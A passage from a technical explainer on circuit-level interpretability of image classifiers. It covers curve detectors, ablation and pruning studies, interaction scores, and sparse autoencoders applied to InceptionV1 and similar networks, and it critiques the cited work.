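When the researchers showed drawn curves to both networks, the artificial units approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. But Shah notes that the artificial version did not handle different colours and textures the way the original does. *Image Model Interpretability* lists, as an open research problem, adding colour to hand-coded curve detectors and measuring how much performance this can recover.

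The rebuild shows that combining lines and early curves along an arc is enough to produce roughly the right responses to drawn curves. It doesn't prove that InceptionV1 computes them exactly this way, because different circuits can compute the same function. For example, the edge unit |*x*₁ − *x*₂| from earlier adds the outputs of two ReLUs, but a network could use max pooling to compute the same value as 2 × max(*x*₁, *x*₂) − *x*₁ − *x*₂, and comparing responses couldn't distinguish the two. The evidence for the curve circuit is stronger than matching responses alone because the researchers had also examined the original weights, although many small weights remain unexplained.

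Curves are also a fairly easy case for a network with pooling. The mixed3b detectors respond most strongly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, while neighbouring cells in their maps are 8 pixels apart, so a small loss of position information hardly changes the shape. The result is therefore little evidence about finer arrangements. The ten units also don't account for all curve detection in the layer, since they leave gaps between their orientations. Units that respond to two orientations help to fill these gaps, and in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found further curve features that are not apparent from individual units.

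### Finding a circuit and zeroing it

Ablation means choosing a unit, weight or feature, setting it to zero or another fixed value, and measuring what changes. The network still runs with its ReLUs and pooling, so ablation avoids the linear approximations used to compute expanded weights.

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, choose the units with a score for each pair of units in successive layers:

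$$\text{score}(m\to n)=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{images}}\;|a_m|\,\frac{\partial \lVert a_n\rVert_2}{\partial a_m}$$

Here *a*ₘ is the earlier unit's activation and ‖*a*ₙ‖₂ is the L2 norm of the later unit's feature map. The score is high if the earlier unit is active on the chosen images and raising its activation would also raise the later unit's. An algorithm then picks *k* units per layer by sweeping back and forth through the layers. At each layer, it keeps the units whose scores with the units chosen in the neighbouring layers have the highest total, and it stops when the selection no longer changes.

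The score can reveal connections that cancel in expanded weights. For example, the boundary unit |*a* − *b*| has expanded weights of zero. Suppose one image has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and another has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. For *a*, the first image contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and the second contributes 0 × (−1) = 0, so the average is ½. The average for *b* is also ½.

Rajaram and colleagues first checked their method on the car circuit in InceptionV1. With 100 photographs of cars and *k* = 5, the algorithm found the car unit in mixed4c and the three mixed4b units for windows, wheels and car bodies that Olah and colleagues had identified by hand. It found more car-selective units as well.

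For a stricter test, the researchers built a dataset called CatFish, in which they knew the right answer. Each image shows two small photographs on a plain background, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and the category is the pair. Ten concepts make up 20 categories. The researchers trained InceptionV1 further on 60,000 of these images and searched for each concept's circuit using 25 images that contained only that concept. They then cut the circuit in three steps:

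1. Run the network normally and save the activations in the circuit's first two layers.
2. Run it again with the circuit's units in the first layer set to zero.
3. Restore the saved activations of every second-layer unit outside the circuit, and let the network finish.

Cutting a circuit removes only the influence of its first-layer units on its second-layer units. Cutting the circuits made the network much worse at categories that contained the concept and slightly better at the others. Cutting the most active units had a smaller effect, and cutting random units or those with the largest weights had almost none. So large weights alone were a poor guide to which units mattered, although Olah and colleagues had used them more selectively, starting from a unit they had already identified.

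Without the sports-car circuit, the network could no longer recognize sports cars but could still recognize loafers. When shown a picture containing both, it was about equally likely to choose any of the categories that include a loafer. The circuits for whole categories also overlapped strongly with the combined circuits for their two concepts.

However, CatFish tests only one simple kind of combination. The category depends on which two things appear, not on how they are arranged, and a network could identify it by adding up the evidence for each. The experiment therefore doesn't show how features combine spatially or whether they interact in the statistical sense.

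Rajaram and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP tends to misread a red traffic light if the picture contains text that says it is green. Removing the circuit for text, which made up 6% of the connections in one layer, raised accuracy on such pictures from 3% to 87%. They tried several layers and circuit sizes, so the best result may be somewhat optimistic.

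### Pruning a network down to one unit

The opposite experiment keeps a circuit and removes everything else. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, look for the smallest part of a network that preserves one unit's response. If *f*(θ; *x*) is the unit's response to image *x* in a network with weights θ, they want pruned weights θ̄ that solve

$$\min_{\bar\theta}\sum_{x}\big|f(\theta;x)-f(\bar\theta;x)\big|\quad\text{with at most }\kappa\text{ non-zero entries in }\bar\theta$$

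Each entry must keep its original value or become zero. Pruning for efficiency usually involves retraining the remaining weights, but retraining could create a new circuit instead of revealing an existing one.

There are too many combinations to try, so Hamblin and colleagues estimate the importance of each kernel, the grid of weights between one earlier channel and one later one. Their best method multiplies the kernel's contribution at each position by the target unit's gradient with respect to that contribution, then averages the absolute values. This is a linear estimate of the effect of removing the kernel, and max pooling can make it inaccurate. In the window (3, 2.9), the estimated drop from removing the 3 is 3, but the true drop is 0.1. The researchers then run the pruned network, which tests the selected kernels with the real pooling.

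They applied the method to 60 units in each of several networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the correlation between each unit's original responses and its responses in the pruned network at 13 levels of pruning. Gradient-based selection preserved the responses better than keeping the largest weights did.

Some units' circuits could shrink much further than others. In a version of AlexNet trained to use few weights, the responses of all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with the originals after half of the relevant kernels were removed. Some units needed far fewer kernels. The responses of one unit in AlexNet's third layer stayed highly correlated with the originals when only 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it remained. The synthetic image for this unit looks complicated, but the 13 kernels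 mainly detect a magenta dot to the right of centre.

A high correlation is limited evidence that the pruned unit behaves like the original. If the pruned unit's activations were all exactly half the originals, the correlation would still be 1. The researchers also measured the correlation on the same photographs they used to choose the kernels. If a second pattern excites the original unit but appears in only a few of the 2,000 photographs, the pruned unit could stop responding to it with little effect on the correlation.

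### One unit, several circuits

Because the importance scores depend on the images, Hamblin and colleagues could also look for the part of a circuit that handles one kind of image. One polysemantic unit in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the faces and cylinders shared a visual property, the same kernels should handle both.

The researchers pruned the network once to preserve the unit's responses to terriers and once to preserve its responses to cylinders. As pruning continued, each network lost the response to the other category well before it lost the one being preserved. The two resulting circuits shared most of the first layer but diverged after it. As a control, the researchers divided the images at random into two mixed groups, and the resulting circuits were nearly the same. This suggests that the unit combines two separate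 computations, and that a single weight leading out of it carries the results of both.

A unit with a single meaning can also have several circuits. A fourth-layer unit responds to concentric circles, so Hamblin and colleagues drew quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations. A circuit that preserved the response to one arc also preserved it for larger and smaller arcs at the same orientation, but not for arcs at other orientations. Circuits for two different orientations shared less than 10% of their kernels. Corners inhibited the unit, again through largely separate kernels for different orientations. The circle detector seems to combine evidence from arcs at many orientations with evidence against corners, although its synthetic image shows only the arcs.

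### Whether the same circuit comes back

A circuit that changes when researchers use slightly different photographs to find it may reflect those photographs more than the network. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this by running their standard search 1,000 times, randomly leaving out 60% of the photographs on average. Each search ranks the channels in each block of the network by their relevance to one category and selects the top ones. They kept only the channels selected in more than 95% of the runs.

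This gives a guarantee about small changes to the image collection. Suppose someone replaces one image. On average, 60% of the subsets don't include it and give the same result as before. At worst, the channel disappears from the results for the other 40%, so a channel selected in over 95% of cases is still selected in over 55%, a majority. In general, if *p* is the probability of leaving out each image and τ is the required share of votes, a majority survives up to

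$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

changes. With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, *r* is 1. To allow five changes with the same τ, each search would have to leave out about 89% of the images.

The table shows results for ResNet-101 on 100 categories, at the circuit size with the highest accuracy. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are especially hard for classifiers.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Channels kept | ImageNet-A accuracy | Channels kept |
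|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 78% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Ordinary circuits | 83% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Stable circuits | 95% | 34% | 94% | 34% |

Surprisingly, a third of the network does much better than the whole. Anani and colleagues attribute this to the discarded channels responding to misleading context. For the category "digital watch", the stable channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the discarded, unstable ones respond to wrists and hands.

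But the test also makes the task easier. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own category, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing the channels that support other categories makes a network more likely to behave this way. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test the crocodile circuit on pictures of other things and count how often it still labels them "crocodile". The stability guarantee doesn't rule it out, because a stable circuit can still have this bias.

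A circuit that works in isolation may also behave differently inside the full network, where other channels add to its output or cancel it. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the overlap between the circuits for different categories ranges from under 1% to over 99%. The paper suggests that the full network must use inhibition to resolve conflicts between competing pathways. Pruning the competing pathways would hide that inhibition.

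Other recent methods look for the circuits a network uses on a single image. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) finds several circuits for one image, each for a different visual concept. One example from ResNet-50 has 20 circuits. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) first masks as much of the image as possible without changing the network's answer, then traces the most active channels. For one photograph of a dog, ResNet-18 gave the same answer with only about 5% of the pixels visible, and its confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53.

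Suhail and colleagues score a connection by adding up the absolute values of its kernel's weights and multiplying the sum by the earlier channel's overall activity. Neither number depends on position. For example, the invented window grid from the last section, with three weights of 2 at the top and three of −1 at the bottom, has a sum of 9 even when turned upside down. The resulting diagram could show that windows and wheels both feed a car unit, but not which should be on top.

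### A score for joint effects

Removing features one at a time doesn't show whether they interact in the statistical sense. For that, researchers need the response *f* in four cases: with both features, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. The interaction score is

$$I=f(\text{both})-f(\text{first})-f(\text{second})+f(\text{neither})$$

If the two effects add up, the score is 0. It is positive if the features do more together than separately, and negative if they do less. The table shows this for some of the earlier examples, with each feature either absent (0) or present (1).

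| Computation | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car unit with a bias of −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car unit with a bias of 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary unit \|*a* − *b*\| | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Maximum over two positions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average over two positions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Max pooling gives a score of −1 for two copies of the same feature in one window, even if the network has learned nothing about how they relate. A search for strong interactions could therefore return many neighbouring copies of the same edge. Researchers can avoid this by comparing features from different channels, which pooling doesn't mix, or copies in windows that don't overlap. In both cases pooling alone gives a score of 0, so any interaction must come from another part of the network.

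### Smoothing out the kinks

Testing every pair of features this way takes a great many runs of the network. A common shortcut is the mixed second derivative, which measures how the effect of one feature changes as the other changes slightly. For a smooth function, adding up this derivative over all values of *a* and *b* between 0 and 1 gives the interaction score exactly:

$$I=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial b}\;da\,db$$

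But the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero everywhere except at its kinks, where they don't exist. The first car unit computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1.5), so its whole interaction of 0.5 comes from the kink at *a* + *b* = 1.5. An actual image will almost never fall exactly on a kink, so a second derivative calculated for that image will miss the interaction.

One solution is to replace the ReLU with a similar function that bends gradually, such as softplus:

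$$s_\beta(t)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta t}\big)$$

A larger β makes the bend sharper. With both parts of the car present, the total *t* is 0.5, and the mixed derivative is about 0.24 for β = 1 but only 0.07 for β = 10. At the kink, it is 0.25 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 10. A gentler bend makes the interaction detectable further from the kink, but it also changes the network more. The size of the mixed derivative also depends on β, a setting that the original network doesn't have.

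Smoothing the ReLUs does not remove the kinks in max pooling, so the mixed derivative would still miss the interaction of −1 between neighbouring copies. The p-norm from earlier is a smooth substitute for the max. With p = 2, its mixed derivative when both responses are 1 is about −0.35, and the negative sign correctly indicates that the responses partly replace each other.

### Interactions between parts of an image

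Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, used mixed derivatives in networks with GELU, another smooth relative of the ReLU. They first trained fully connected networks on ten formulas with known interactions. Their method had a 97.5% chance, averaged over the formulas, of ranking a pair of variables that interact above a pair that don't, compared with 92% for the weight-based method of Tsang and colleagues. For interactions among three variables, the figures were 76% and 8%, but this test included only interactions that at least one of the methods had found.

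For images, the researchers started from a convolutional network's feature maps. Let *x*ᵢ be the list of channel values at position *i*, and let *F* be the output that the rest of the network computes from these lists. In the version that worked best, the interaction of position *i* with position *j* is the square of

$$S_{ij}=\sum_{p}\sum_{m}x_{ip}\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_{ip}\,\partial x_{jm}}$$

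where *p* and *m* run over the channels. This measures how much a change at position *j* would alter the importance of position *i*. With one channel and *F* = *x*₁*x*₂, the values *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 3 give *S*₁₂ = 2 and *S*₂₁ = 3. With *F* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, both are 0. The researchers call the method Taylor-CAM, after Grad-CAM, a heat-map method that measures the importance of single positions.

One test used pictures of coloured shapes and questions such as "Which shape is closest to the pink square?" The researchers checked whether the strongest interaction matched the two relevant shapes, using 20 pictures per question. For Grad-CAM, they used its two most important positions instead. GLIDER is an earlier method based on mixed derivatives.

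| Question about a given shape | Taylor-CAM | Grad-CAM | GLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which shape is closest? | 90% | 35% | 60% |
| Which shape is furthest away? | 55% | 50% | 35% |
| How many have the same shape? | 60% | 40% | 45% |

The advantage is clear only for the first question. For the second, the difference between 55% and 50% is one picture out of 20. In a small study with ten people, participants who saw Taylor-CAM's strongest interactions guessed the type of question correctly 76%, 55% and 48% of the time, compared with 44%, 14% and 30% for Grad-CAM.

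In another test, a network had to answer "stop" if a picture contained both a car and a yield sign, which was a red triangle. The strongest interactions connected the sign and a car in some pictures, as expected, but in others they connected one car with all the other cars. Lerman and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the shortcut of checking that no car was red. Every object in a picture had a different colour, so if no car was red, the red object had to be the sign. Pictures in which colours repeat would test this conclusion, because the shortcut would fail on them.

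These results show which parts of an image the later layers combine, but not which channels are responsible, because the score adds up all the channels at each position. They also don't cover interactions in the layers below the chosen feature maps, such as those that max pooling creates. The network used for the questions about shapes is designed to compare pairs of regions, so the method may find less interaction in an ordinary classifier.

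The interaction score also depends on which output is measured. For classifiers, Lerman and colleagues rely on softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, to supply the smoothness. But softmax creates interactions of its own. Suppose there are two categories, and two features each add 1 to the difference between the categories' scores. The probability of the favoured category is 0.5 with neither feature, 0.73 with one and 0.88 with both. This gives an interaction score of −0.08, even though the features' effects on the score difference are additive. To study how a unit combines earlier features, it is safer to measure its activation, or the total before its ReLU, than the network's final probabilities.

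### What to put in place of a removed feature

Researchers who remove a feature must also choose a value to replace its activation, and zero isn't always neutral. Zero is an ordinary value for the curve detector that Cammarata sorted images for, because that detector is active in only 11% of cases. But setting two thirds of a network's channels to zero at once, as in Anani and colleagues' stable circuits, produces a combination of activations that no photograph would. Researchers may then learn little about how later units normally work from the way those units respond.

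Replacing activations with their average can still give unrealistic values. If a unit is 0 at nine positions out of ten and 100 at the tenth, its average is 10, a value it never takes. Rajaram and colleagues instead copied activations from a different photograph. In the ordinary InceptionV1, they replaced the car circuit's activations on sports cars with those from a picture of bananas, and their circuit again affected the output more than circuits chosen by weights or at random. The copied values are individually realistic, but they add evidence for bananas as well as removing evidence for cars, and the mixture of activations from the two pictures may be just as unnatural.

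Interaction scores also depend on the replacement. The first car unit has a score of 0.5 if absent parts are set to 0. If they are set to 0.75 instead, perhaps because that is the average, the unit outputs 0.5 with both parts, 0.25 with only one and 0 with neither, so the score is 0. Both scores are correct, but each measures the effect of a different replacement. A score therefore means little unless the replacement is stated, and a conclusion is more convincing if it holds for several reasonable replacements.

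### Backups

A feature can contribute to a response even if removing it has no effect, because something else can replace it. This happens in max pooling when the two largest responses in a window are similar. In the window (3, 2.9), removing the 3 lowers the output by only 0.1, and removing the 2.9 doesn't change it, so a researcher who tested each separately would conclude that neither matters much. Removing both lowers the output by 3. The interaction score, 3 − 3 − 2.9 + 0 = −2.9, is negative because each response can substitute for the other.

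Inhibition can also provide a backup. Suppose a main unit has an activation of 1, a reserve unit computes ReLU(1 − main), and the output is their sum. Normally the main unit supplies the whole output of 1. If a researcher sets the main unit to 0, the reserve unit rises to 1 and the output stays the same. If the researcher also holds the reserve unit at its original value of 0, the output falls to 0, which reveals the main unit's contribution. Rajaram and colleagues' method similarly restores the saved activations outside the circuit, so it measures the circuit's direct contribution. The effect of an ordinary ablation also includes how the rest of the network adjusts.

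### Moving a feature

These ablations remove a channel or a kernel everywhere in the image, as Shu did with the channels for a cat's tail. They can show that a car unit needs windows and wheels, but not that it needs the windows on top. To test that, researchers could shift a feature map instead of deleting it. With the invented grids from the last section, a window above a wheel adds 4 to the car unit's total. Moving the window map down so that both parts fall in the bottom row would reduce this to 1. If the unit only counted parts, the shift would make no difference. The map would keep its original values except at the edges, so researchers wouldn't need to choose a replacement value for the rest.

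## Learned features in place of single neurons

Shifting the window map would test the effect of windows alone only if the unit responded only to windows. Shifting the map of a polysemantic unit, such as the one in mixed4e that responds to cats and cars, would move both responses. Anthropic (2023) concluded from mixed units like this one that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many researchers therefore look for connections between learned features, which they extract from the activity of many units.

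### Directions and superposition

The activations of all channels at one position form a list of numbers called the activation vector. For one photograph, mixed3b produces 28 × 28 = 784 of these vectors, each with 480 entries. A unit is a single entry, but a feature can instead be a direction, a fixed pattern across the entries that scales with the feature's strength.

Units can be polysemantic because the features' directions don't line up with individual units. If one feature adds (1, 1) to the totals of two units and another adds (1, −1), both units depend on both features, but the sum of the totals depends only on the first feature and the difference only on the second. In superposition, by contrast, a layer has more features than units, so the features' directions have to overlap. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws this distinction and adds that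 some features may not be directions at all.

Overlapping directions make activations ambiguous. Suppose that in a layer with two units, a window adds (1, 0), a wheel adds (0, 1) and fur adds (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8) could come from fur at strength 1, or from a window at strength 0.6 together with a wheel at strength 0.8. If all three features are rare, fur alone is the more likely explanation.

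### The autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder turns this preference for few features into a training objective. For an activation vector *v*, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,v+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The list *z* holds the strengths of the learned features and usually has several times as many entries as *v*. Each column *d*ᵢ of the decoder matrix is the direction that feature *i* adds to the reconstruction. Each row *e*ᵢ of the encoder matrix determines how strongly a given vector activates feature *i*. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises the total activation.

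Both explanations of (0.6, 0.8) reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is λ for fur and 1.4λ for the window and wheel together. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the penalty as a competition in which a feature's activation must improve the reconstruction enough to justify the penalty it adds. The comparison is fair only if the decoder columns can't grow freely, because doubling a column and halving its activation would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Gorton dealt with this by scaling each activation by the length of its column.

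A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ. In the example, fur has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8), but the encoder vector (2.5, 2.5) with a bias of −2.5 detects fur better than the decoder vector would. This encoder outputs 1 for fur and 0 for a window or a wheel alone, but it misses fur at half strength, since (0.3, 0.4) gives −0.75, which the ReLU turns into 0.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so one autoencoder can serve all positions. Each learned feature then has its own feature map, and researchers can collect the photographs that activate it most, synthesise images that activate it, or ablate it, just as they do with units.

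### The weight between two features

A grid of weights can connect learned features too. Let *K* at offset (*x*, *y*) be the slice of the later layer's kernel at that offset, a matrix with one row per later unit and one column per earlier unit. The convolution multiplies each slice by the earlier activation vector at its offset and adds up the results:

$$u(p)=\sum_{x,y}K_{x,y}\,v\big(p+(x,y)\big)+c$$

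An autoencoder on the earlier layer approximates *v* by a constant plus the sum of *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all features. The encoder of the later layer multiplies *u* by *e*ⱼ to obtain the total for feature *j*. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$e_j^{\mathsf T}u(p)\approx\sum_{x,y}\sum_i\big(e_j^{\mathsf T}K_{x,y}\,d_i\big)\,z_i\big(p+(x,y)\big)+\text{constant}$$

The term in brackets is the weight from earlier feature *i* to later feature *j* at offset (*x*, *y*). If both features are single units, it is the ordinary weight between them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) quotes *Zoom In*'s general rule for directions.

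For example, take *d*ᵢ = (0.6, 0.8), *e*ⱼ = (1, 0.5), and these slices for the top and bottom of a kernel:

$$K_{\text{top}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_{\text{bottom}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The top slice turns *d*ᵢ into (2, 0.8), and multiplying by *e*ⱼ gives a weight of 2.4. The bottom slice turns it into (−0.6, −0.4), which gives a weight of −0.8. The earlier feature therefore excites the later one from above and inhibits it from below.

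Apart from reconstruction errors, the formula is exact only if nothing nonlinear lies between the two features. Researchers usually train autoencoders on activations after the ReLU, so the formula gains the mask *D* and the weight becomes *e*ⱼᵀ*D K d*ᵢ. If other inputs keep the second later unit below zero, the top weight in the example is 2 instead of 2.4. The weight between two learned features therefore depends on which later units are active, which is also the main weakness of expanded weights.

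Average pooling avoids this problem because it is linear, so the pooled vector contains the same directions with averaged strengths. Max pooling is worse for learned features than for units, because it takes the maximum of each channel separately and can combine values from different positions into one vector. Suppose one position has a window, (1, 0), and its neighbour has a wheel, (0, 1). The pooled vector is (1, 1), and the fur encoder responds strongly to it, with 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, although neither position contains fur.

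A wheel unit's map is still a map of wheels after pooling, but pooling may not preserve a feature that involves several units. Training the autoencoder on the pooled vectors avoids part of this problem, because the decoder directions then describe the input to the next convolution. Some of the features it learns may still be accidental combinations like the one above.

The path between neighbouring InceptionV1 modules contains bottlenecks, ReLUs and some max pooling, so weights between their learned features are predictions that need testing. Bozoukov describes an alternative that uses ablation. This method removes the activation vector most closely related to a feature, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks for the learned feature with the most similar direction. It runs the real network, but removing a whole vector also removes every other feature at that position.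 In language models, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) combines the two approaches. It compares encoder and decoder vectors with the model's own weights, then tests each prediction with an ablation.

### Curves between the curve units

Gorton trained autoencoders on the five early layers of InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues had catalogued. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Sampling favored positions with large activations because most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce small ones. In mixed3b, the autoencoder covered only the 5-by-5 branch, where the curve units are concentrated. That branch has 96 channels, and the autoencoder learned eight times as many features.

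Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations between those of the units. Gorton tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used to test the units, so the evidence doesn't depend on labelling photographs by eye.

The autoencoder also split some mixed units into separate features. One mixed3b unit responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. Another unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve features, but a third feature still responded to both orientations.

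Gorton suspected that this third feature was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger, which fits the suspicion. This result also shows that the list of features depends on λ, which the network itself doesn't determine.

When Gorton trained autoencoders on all branches of mixed3b together, no feature lay entirely in the 5-by-5 branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weights there, and curve features were among the most concentrated. Many features seemed to involve several branches, which an autoencoder trained on only one branch can't show. The paper is an early report that presents examples, so it doesn't establish what share of InceptionV1's features an autoencoder can recover.

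### Animals in the middle layers

Bozoukov continued with mixed4a to mixed4e, using autoencoders that keep only the 32 largest feature activations at each position and set the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features, so the loss needs no penalty term. Bozoukov also tied the encoder to the decoder to reduce the number of dead features, which rarely activate. The autoencoders had 16 times as many features as input channels and were trained on the ten largest activation vectors from each photograph.

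Many features that relied on the 5-by-5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c responded to animals in a particular pose or part of the picture. In mixed4d and mixed4e, such features were more specific to species. One circuit starts in mixed4b with features for animals facing left and facing right. Both lead to an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which leads to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The step from the left-facing and right-facing features to the animal-face feature resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues traced through individual units.

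Bozoukov takes such cases as evidence that each branch specialises and that the specialisation carries over from layer to layer. The animal-face feature has about 40% of its norm in the 5-by-5 branch, which has 64 of mixed4c's 512 channels, or one eighth. A vector spread evenly over all the channels would have about 35% of its Euclidean norm in that branch, because the norm grows with the square root of the number of channels. If Bozoukov used the Euclidean norm, 40% is barely more than an even spread would give.

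Networks without local pooling don't necessarily yield cleaner features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied the final stage of a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft. Some of the learned features were interpretable, but others were polysemantic, and their maps located the relevant parts only coarsely.

A recognisable feature is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon because the analysis did not correct for testing many locations at once. The equivalent control here would be to train the same autoencoder on an untrained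 copy of InceptionV1 and count the features that look just as convincing.

### Blocks of directions

An ordinary sparse autoencoder represents a curve's orientation with a separate feature for each range of angles. But orientation varies continuously and returns to its starting point after 360 degrees, so a circle might describe it better than a list. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, therefore replaced single directions with blocks of several directions. The reconstruction is

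$$\hat v=\sum_{g}z_g D_g$$

where *D*_g contains the directions of block *g* and *z*_g is a short list of coordinates instead of a single strength. The method limits how many blocks are active, but within an active block the coordinates can take any values. The length of *z*_g shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows which version of the feature is present, such as a curve's orientation.

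One of their three variants shrinks each block as a whole:

$$z_g\;\longrightarrow\;\max\!\Big(1-\frac{\theta}{\lVert z_g\rVert_2},\,0\Big)\,z_g$$

With θ = 1, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and becomes (0, 0). Rotating a block's axes changes the coordinates but not their length, so the choice of axes doesn't affect which blocks stay active. A ReLU on each coordinate would depend on the axes and would set every negative coordinate to zero.

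To test the methods where they knew the answer, Fel and colleagues generated artificial vectors by adding up points from a few circles, spheres and other shapes. The score is the share of each shape's variance that the matching block recovers:

| Method | Share of variance recovered |
|---|---|
| Best possible result | 0.99 |
| Block methods | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 0.53 |

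The ordinary autoencoder split each shape across many features, so no single feature could reconstruct it. The test favours blocks because the researchers built the data from shapes that fit the assumption behind blocks. The test shows that the methods work when that assumption is true.

There is some evidence that the assumption is useful for real activations. The researchers measured how many bits it takes to describe activations from DINOv3, a vision transformer, to a fixed accuracy. Blocks needed fewer bits than single directions, and blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest. Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to specify which features are active. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 single directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

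### One loop for all orientations

In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues drew curves at each angle θ and recorded the block's contribution to the activation vector, which traced a closed loop. They then split the loop into waves:

$$m(\theta)=m_0+\sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first repeats after 360 degrees, so it distinguishes all orientations. The second repeats after 180 degrees, so it is the same for opposite curves, such as an opening and a closing bracket. The researchers suggest that units that respond to opposite curves depend on this second wave. If so, some of the double-curve units might be a natural part of the loop rather than mixtures of two unrelated features.

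The researchers conclude that the curve units all read from one continuous manifold, a smooth low-dimensional shape in activation space, and that the separate curve features in Gorton's autoencoder are an artefact of the method. A loop by itself is unsurprising. *Curve Detectors* had already reported that each unit's response fades gradually as a curve turns away from the preferred orientation. As a curve makes a full turn, the responses of any set of such units change smoothly and return to their starting values, so they trace a closed loop.

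Separate detectors can also produce similar waves. Suppose each unit computes ReLU(cos(θ − φ) − 0.5) for its own preferred orientation φ, so that it responds only within 60 degrees of φ. The first three waves in these units' responses account for 61%, 30% and 8% of the variance. The real figures are different, but strong second and third waves alone don't show that the network does more than combine ordinary detectors with overlapping ranges. Fel and colleagues compared their waves with a random baseline, but detectors like these would be a stricter one. Their stronger result is that one block can represent the whole family, which both the units and the ordinary autoencoder divide up.

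### What happens to the circuit

Although the curve units belong to a loop, the hand-built network in *Curve Circuits* still reproduces their responses, and its weights are still real. But a diagram with a separate arrow between each pair of detectors can make one regular relationship look like many independent ones.

Suppose two layers each have eight curve detectors at 45-degree intervals, and at one kernel offset the weight from a detector at angle α to one at angle β is *w* cos(α − β). A diagram of single neurons needs 64 weights. If each layer's detectors are instead treated as one two-dimensional block, an orientation has the coordinates (cos α, sin α), and the 2-by-2 matrix with *w* on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere gives all 64. Each weight is *w* times the dot product of two orientation vectors, so when *w* is positive, a detector excites later detectors with the same orientation,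 has no effect on perpendicular ones and inhibits opposite ones. In general, the weight between two blocks at an offset is a small matrix, equal to the later block's encoder matrix times the kernel slice times the earlier block's decoder directions.

Neighbouring curve detectors respond to many of the same curves, so if one is removed, the others can make up for its loss. Removing the whole block would therefore be a better test of whether a later unit depends on curves than removing a single detector.

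A discussion in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, argues that most circuit analysis "can adapt with little change" to features with several dimensions, as long as the features still add up linearly. If they don't, it is again unclear what a weight means.

### When the brightest patch misleads

Researchers usually start naming a learned feature by looking at where in an image it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak found in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) that these places can be misleading. They trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's vision transformer, whose attention passes information between image patches. One feature, which they labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of floor, although the evidence for despair was elsewhere in the picture, in spilled pills and a frowning face.

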